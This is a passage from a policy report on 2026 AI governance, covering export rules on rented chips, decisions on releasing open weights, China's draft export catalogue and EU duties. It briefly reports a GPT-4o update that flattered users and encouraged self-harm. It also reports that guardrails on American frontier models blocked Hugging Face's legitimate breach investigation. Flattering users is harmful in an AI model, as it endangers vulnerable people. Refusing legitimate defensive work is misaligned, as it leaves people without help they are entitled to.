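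Delays at these laboratories would also affect people outside China, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The forecast that the lag could grow to nine months is partly based on this possibility. The rule may therefore delay a criminal group more by postponing the next Kimi or GLM model than by stopping the group from renting chips.

### What a provider can see without reading customers' data

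Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, point out that cloud providers can already track how much computing each customer uses, because they charge for it. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that providers can use this kind of information to estimate the size of a job and tell whether it is training or inference, without looking at confidential data.

| What the provider can observe | What it can infer | What remains uncertain |
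|---|---|---|
| Ownership and payment records | Who the customer is and who controls it | Whether the customer is acting for someone else |
| Number of chips and length of rental | The most computing the customer could have done | How much it actually did |
| Power use | How busy the chips are | What they are working on |
| Network traffic | Whether the job resembles training or inference | What the model is learning |

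The number of chips and the length of the rental set an upper limit on the size of a training run. Power readings can narrow the estimate because they help the provider tell a busy cluster from one that is idle much of the time.

Training and inference usually produce different patterns of chip use and network traffic. In pretraining, the chips stay busy for weeks and exchange weight updates at regular intervals, with little traffic to the outside. A server that answers the public is busier at some times of day than others, and constantly receives requests and sends answers. Reinforcement learning looks more like inference than pretraining does, because most of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks. As developers move more of their computing into post-training, providers may find it harder to recognise training from these patterns alone.

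The November rule mostly doesn't depend on such patterns, because its threshold applies to the computing a company has access to, whether or not the company uses it. The provider needs to know only who owns the customer and how many chips are involved. However, the exemption for recommender systems and the provision on customers that train models for restricted companies both depend on the purpose of the work. Katten advises data centres to have customers state in their contracts what they will use the chips for, and to reserve the right to inspect and to cut customers off.

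These checks reduce customers' privacy even if nobody reads their files. A sudden order for thousands of chips can reveal a company's plans, and the rule makes data centres share information about their customers with chip suppliers. Tan notes that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor customers' work, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical means to do so. A provider that uses only billing and ownership records intrudes much less than one that inspects programs and data, but it has to rely more on what the customer tells it.

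Checking who owns a customer is likely to be the weakest part of the system. Billing software counts chips automatically, but finding out who controls a company may require documents from several countries. A data centre also has an incentive to be lenient, because it earns money from the customer it is supposed to investigate. The rule counters this incentive by making the chip supplier responsible as well, since a data centre that fails to satisfy its supplier may not get its next delivery.

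### Who falls outside the rule

The threshold is far above what most people, including a novice working alone, need to run or adapt a model. Eight B300 chips can run Kimi K3 and have a combined TPP of 432,000, less than 4% of the threshold. Even the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for serving many users would reach 29% if they were B300s.

The rule also depends on where a company has its headquarters, because its purpose is to keep large amounts of computing from China and other rivals. It therefore does not cover a criminal group in an unrestricted country, however many chips the group rents. The January 2024 proposal was better suited to finding criminals, because it would have made American cloud companies identify their foreign customers in general. Neither measure would have detected an American customer with harmful plans.

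Data centres in the United States are another gap. A chip that stays in the country has not been exported, so the new rule does not apply to a Chinese company that rents it there. Tan thinks Chinese companies have preferred to rent in other countries because the American government can collect intelligence more easily at home. The new rule makes renting abroad harder for them. Closing both routes would probably require Congress to act, since BIS has few powers over sales within the United States.

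The rule also covers only chips that fall under American law. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The number of chips overstates how much American computing power they can replace. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 4-bit numbers, compared with 5 × 10¹⁶ for Nvidia's current Rubin chip.

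Chinese developers have started to adapt. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says that Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on training systems, while Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad. He expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of Western chips. If they can, the rule will have given the United States some time but may also have strengthened a competitor.

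BIS's capacity to enforce the rule is also uncertain. Tan cites findings by the Government Accountability Office, the American government's auditor, that BIS was already struggling to police exports of physical chips. BIS now also has to judge the customer lists of data centres around the world.

### Objections and replies

Nvidia has argued that broad access to American computing ties foreign developers to American technology. A laboratory that rents Nvidia chips writes its software for them and so has a reason to keep using them. Supporters of controls reply that the same laboratory uses the chips to build models that compete with American ones. Both effects are real, but a laboratory can train a rival model on a rented cluster within months, while the benefit of keeping a customer lasts only while there is no good Chinese alternative. China's government is already pressing its companies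 to use domestic chips, which weakens Nvidia's argument more for customers in China than for those elsewhere.

The former congressman writing in Townhall compares chip controls to a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and the American industry lost business. His article is about the bills in Congress, but the argument also applies to the November rule, because customers who have to prove who their own customers are might prefer a supplier that doesn't require this.

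For now they have few other suppliers, because China is short of advanced chips and has few to export. The comparison could become more accurate if that changes. Huawei's growth doesn't prove that American controls are to blame, since it took place in China, where the government favours domestic chips anyway.

Tan reports the objection that INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips were enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. That is correct for the frontier of 2026. However, if the chips were B200s running at 40% utilisation, they could have matched Inkling's pretraining compute in about two months. They would also exceed the new threshold almost sevenfold, and Tencent's 15,000 chips in Japan would exceed it 45-fold. The rentals the rule was written to stop are therefore large enough to matter, even if no single one could produce a frontier model.

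Some critics would rather keep the restriction in reserve. They argue that the United States can cut off rented computing only once, and that the threat might be more useful in negotiations than the cutoff. American intelligence agencies may also be able to learn what Chinese companies are doing while those companies rent from American providers. Supporters answer that a ban on selling chips makes little sense if the buyer can rent them elsewhere, and that closing the rental market makes permission to buy chips more valuable. Since 19 November the debate has mostly been about how generously BIS should grant licences, which it could still use as a bargaining tool.

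China may also retaliate. Its foreign ministry has called the American actions an abuse of export controls and promised "necessary measures", according to UA.News' *US confirms investigation into Singapore’s Megaspeed*. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American arms manufacturers need, and it restricted rare-earth exports after America extended its controls in 2025. Southeast Asian countries have less power to respond but could lose investment, mainly because of the dispute between America and China.

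The Chip Security Act, which is also due to go into the defence bill, would require a way to locate exported chips or monitor stocks of them. The Semiconductor Industry Association called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection became somewhat weaker on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where Nvidia's processors are. The software would help investigators find smuggled chips, but it would not show who had rented chips that stayed in place.

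## Deciding whether to release weights: developers' thresholds and governments' rules

A government can tighten or relax its rules on rented chips as circumstances change, but nobody can take back model weights that people have already downloaded. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later.

OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month and OpenAI could not have withdrawn. Governments face the same limit. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, Fable 5 returned on 1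 July with additional safeguards. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would not have affected existing copies.

### The case for openness

A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records to an outside company. A university can adapt a model to a language that large developers neglect, and a factory without reliable internet can still use one. Researchers who study how models work internally need the weights, because a provider's server usually returns only text. Access to the weights also lets outsiders check a developer's claims, as CAISI did when it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

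Open weights can also help defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face, which runs the largest platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the guardrails on American frontier models had blocked its requests. People who investigate an attack have to work with attack code, so filters can easily misclassify their requests as malicious.

In July 2026, 32 companies and industry organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) summarises their argument that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology in few hands. The Commerce Department's order had just given foreign customers a reason to agree. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned of the damage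 if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight.

### The case for restriction

A developer tests a model for weeks before release, but attackers can work on the weights for years, with better tools and more training data than the testers had. People may therefore keep getting more capability out of the model after release, when the developer can no longer stop them. If the developer has misjudged the risk, other people bear most of the harm, while the developer keeps the users and reputation it gained from the release.

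Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children. The developers of those models can't see who is doing this or cut off their access.

Advocates of restriction also doubt that defenders gain as much as attackers. An attacker can use a newly found flaw at once, but a defender has to repair it, distribute the repair and wait for people to install it. Many of the other benefits don't depend on the newest weights. The hospital could use last year's model, and a developer could give vetted researchers access to the newest one without releasing the weights.

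Defenders pose a problem for both sides because they need models as good as the attackers'. The letter's signatories think only open release gives enough defenders such models. Their opponents would give selected defenders access first, so someone has to decide who qualifies. Hugging Face's experience suggests that closed providers sometimes misjudge who qualifies.

### The marginal-risk test

Many developers try to settle the matter by asking what a release would add to the tools people already have:

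marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term includes the harm people can already do with search engines, older models and closed models. Subtracting it keeps a developer from counting help that is freely available elsewhere against a new model. OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines Lab used it for Inkling.

How much GLM-5.3 added depends on what it is compared with. It was about as good at building attacks as Claude Mythos Preview, which was four months older, so it added little compared with closed models. But Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so GLM-5.3 added a great deal for a criminal who could never have used Mythos Preview.

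The test can also approve a long series of small steps, as Wallace and colleagues warned. Suppose that developers accept any release that adds no more than 3 points on a 100-point test of dangerous ability, and that the best downloadable model scores 40. After ten such releases the best model scores

40 + 10 × 3 = 70

Each developer passed the test, though perhaps none would have approved a jump from 40 to 70. Real steps can also be large. Kimi K3's weights came out six weeks after GLM-5.2's, and it got about 50% further in the same simulated network attack.

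A developer could instead measure every release against what was available on a fixed date, so that successive small increases count toward a total. But if a rival has already published a model that scores 67, withholding one that scores 68 deprives users of its benefits and barely hinders an attacker. A fixed baseline works only if all the leading developers stop releasing weights at about the same level of capability, which no single developer can arrange.

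### The framework of Concordia AI and Z.ai

The most detailed attempt to set thresholds for open weights is the framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.ai. It asks developers to judge four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, for what purpose and under whose oversight.
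- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from a hostile user to a careless modification.
- **Enabling capability:** what a well-resourced actor could get the model to do after altering it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can prevent harm or recover from it, for example by repairing software quickly or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb.

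Tse and colleagues set a lower threshold for open weights because the same ability does more damage when people can use it without a provider's safeguards. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people ask a model for help with an attack, and a closed provider's filters and account checks stop 900 of them. If the weights are public, all 1,000 can get help. That is ten times as many, not counting people who avoided the closed model because its provider monitored users. A developer therefore can't simply copy the threshold for a closed product.

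The scheme's weakest part is its treatment of resilience. Tse and colleagues say that whether a model is acceptable can depend on how resilient the receiving society is. But released weights can be downloaded in every country on the same day, including those that are slow to patch their software. A cautious developer would have to judge the release by the least prepared country, and the framework provides no way to measure preparedness.

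The framework sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can release the model in full. In the yellow zone, the framework calls for restricted or staged release, because the customer checks and filters that the developer of a closed model could rely on are useless once the weights are public. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. The red lines come from a companion framework, and the developer makes the final decision by weighing all four factors without a formula. Two developers could therefore apply the framework honestly to the same model and reach different decisions.

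Tse and colleagues also propose less testing for models further behind the closed frontier, with only light checks for those well below it. That saves effort, but as the frontier advances, a model can fall well behind it and still be able to attack a hospital. The red lines would therefore have to catch what the lighter checks miss.

### What developers did in 2026

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, during which it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Ding and Anderson report that it also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity.

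Two weeks is long enough to repair some flaws the developer already knows about, but it can't help with flaws the model will find later, such as those it used against Firefox in Epoch AI's test. Z.ai acknowledged at the time of the announcement that it couldn't control how people would modify or use the weights.

Tencent and Moonshot tried to change the models themselves by reducing the offensive hacking abilities of Tencent's Hy4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, both released in early November. Ding and Anderson do not say how much ability the models lost. Kimi K3.1 Pro later failed Hacktron's PHP task, but so did GLM-5.3, so its failure doesn't show whether the reduction worked.

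Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 19 days after China proposed restrictions on exporting such technology. That is too little time to filter the data and pretrain a large model again, so Moonshot may have made the change after pretraining. But it may have started before the proposal, since the Commerce Ministry had been meeting developers by July. If it did make the change after pretraining, an attacker can probably reverse it with much less effort than if it had filtered the data. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing offensive material from training strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but is "not perfect".

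Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, the only reliable option, but safety may not have been the reason. Graham Webster of Stanford writes in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that Alibaba had already kept its best model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons. The company has also continued to publish smaller models, including Qwen 3.8 27B in August.

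### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, more people get access at each step. A developer might start with outside testers, then sell the model's outputs from its own servers, then offer fine-tuning there, and publish the weights last. It can stop or reverse the release at any point before it publishes the weights.

The value of waiting depends on what the developer learns. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being safe to publish, in which case the release is worth 100 units to society, and a 5% chance of causing harm worth 1,000. Waiting for a month of tests costs 5 of the 100 units. If the tests catch four out of five dangerous models, and the developer then withholds those, the expected values are

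- release now: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45
- test first: 0.95 × 95 − 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 80

If the tests caught only one dangerous model in ten, waiting would also yield about 45, and the month would have been wasted. The example ignores safe models that fail the tests by mistake, and including them would make waiting look worse. A two-week delay is therefore hard to judge without knowing which tests the developer ran and whether a bad result could have stopped the release.

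Some developers let only approved users download the weights. This preserves many of the benefits for research, but every recipient can copy the weights. Because one careless recipient is enough to cause a leak, the method is safer with ten laboratories than with ten thousand customers.

### Tracing altered copies

After releasing a model's weights, a developer can still try to trace where they go. Researchers can compare two sets of weights to infer whether one was derived from the other. A developer can also hide a watermark in the weights, a pattern meant to survive further training, or make the model leave a statistical trace in its text. Tse and colleagues say that someone who makes an effort can defeat these methods, but that the methods still make anonymous misuse harder.

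Tracing works best on public platforms such as Hugging Face and ModelScope, where people upload altered models. A platform could identify a copy of GLM-5.3 that has had its refusals removed, then take it down or check who is downloading it. This is a large job because there are so many copies. Mondaq reports that Qwen models have passed a billion downloads and form the basis of about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. People also tend to leave out the original licence's restrictions when they upload altered versions.

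None of this affects a copy on a private computer. After an attack, investigators might be able to tell which model the attacker used, but the same model may be on a million other machines.

### China's draft export catalogue

China has gone further than the United States towards regulating the weights of open models. On 16 October 2026 its ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Exporters would need a licence for a large model's core technology, including its weights, if the model crosses any of three thresholds.

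| Threshold | Chinese models above it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute | None released |
| At least two trillion weights | Four, including Kimi K3 |
| Among the world's top ten in certain rankings | Depends on the ranking |

ChinaTalk (2026) puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the compute threshold. Chinese developers are short of chips and build mixture-of-experts models, so the size threshold covers models that fall below the compute threshold. A developer could avoid the size threshold by keeping a model just under two trillion parameters, although the top-ten rule might still apply. That rule covers performance, usage, safety and training efficiency, among other things, but the draft doesn't name an organisation to do the ranking.

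China's Commerce Ministry says that open-source releases will get automatic licences, so exports can proceed upon registration, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Technology that is already public falls outside the controls. But Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute finds it unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice, as Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Even if the government clears every application at first, it will have a procedure for refusing later ones.

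The draft is stricter on hacking. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists a complete ban on exporting certain AI technology that generates malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies, not prohibited ones. The ban might cover a general-purpose model that is good at hacking, which gives developers a reason to reduce that ability before they publish the model.

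One part of the announcement already applies. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before transferring any of the listed technologies abroad. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) gives the licensing of a model's weights to foreign users as an example of such a transfer, and stresses that registering is different from getting a licence. The registration requirement hasn't stopped open releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their releases within a week, according to a state media account cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

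The public consultation ended on 15 November. On 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue as a proposal. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so developers have an incentive to publish large models before the final version takes effect, as ChinaTalk points out.

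### The American debate over targeted bans

The United States has no general restriction on publishing weights. In a July 2024 report, the White House found no need for one at the time (Fortune, 2024). Even the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced, did not restrict open weights.

The debate returned in July 2026 with Kimi K3. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) says that officials were considering security warnings and limits on government purchasing, and that the Commerce Department had earlier considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred banning particular Chinese models to banning all of them.

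The open letter was a response to such plans. Its signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they opposed prohibition. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Both sides had commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft sells access to such models. According to The Decoder, Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly lobbying in private for restrictions on Chinese models, which undercut their prices, although OpenAI had signed the letter.

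According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October the US government had put no Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation. A targeted ban would mainly affect law-abiding American companies. It could protect them from hidden flaws in a particular model and take customers away from the model's developer, but criminals could still obtain the weights just as easily.

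### The European Union's duties

The European Union's AI Act regulates developers rather than exports. It exempts most open-weight models from some documentation duties, but not models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, conduct adversarial testing, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, whether or not the weights are public.

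Inkling, at about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is just over the 10²⁵ threshold, and so are the largest Chinese models. A smaller model can be nearly as capable and stay under it. Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion weights, would have reached the threshold only after about 62 trillion training tokens, well over the 45 trillion used for Inkling. The duties also fit open-weight models imperfectly. A developer can evaluate a model before release, but it will hear of few incidents on other people's computers, and protecting the weights from theft achieves little once they are published.

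A company that alters someone else's model becomes its provider, with duties of its own, once the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a numerical test: further training has to use more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. For Inkling that is

1.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

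or about $7 million of rented chips at October's price. Fine-tuning Inkling on 100 million tokens uses about 1/150,000 of that amount, and removing a model's refusals often takes less data still. The change that matters most for misuse is therefore far too cheap to trigger the numerical test, even though it could greatly increase the risk.

### What the rules change for each actor

| Rule | Lone novice | Criminal group | Laboratory | Copies already downloaded |
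|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's draft catalogue | Might lose access to future models | The same | Chinese developers must register and may need a licence | Exempt |
| American ban on a particular model | Could still find a copy | Would ignore the ban | An American company could not build on the model | Would still work |
| EU duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | May get a better-tested model | Far below the one-third test | Must test models and report incidents | Would still work |

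None of these rules would take a model away from the novice or the criminal group. At most, they could affect what becomes available next by changing the decisions of a few large developers. The rules do constrain those developers, because they have reputations, offices and customers to lose.

The Chinese rule could have the largest effect, since most of the best open-weight models come from China. If Beijing stopped licensing the release of the country's strongest models, foreigners could still use them through Chinese servers, which the draft rule does not restrict. The developer could then monitor that use, as it can with any closed model. The criminal group would have to accept the monitoring or switch to the best open-weight model from another country.

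On Raschka's index in early December, Amazon's Ergo was 82 days further behind the closed frontier than the best Chinese open-weight model. If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights entirely and that gap held, switching to American models would set the group back by less than three months, unless American developers stopped too.
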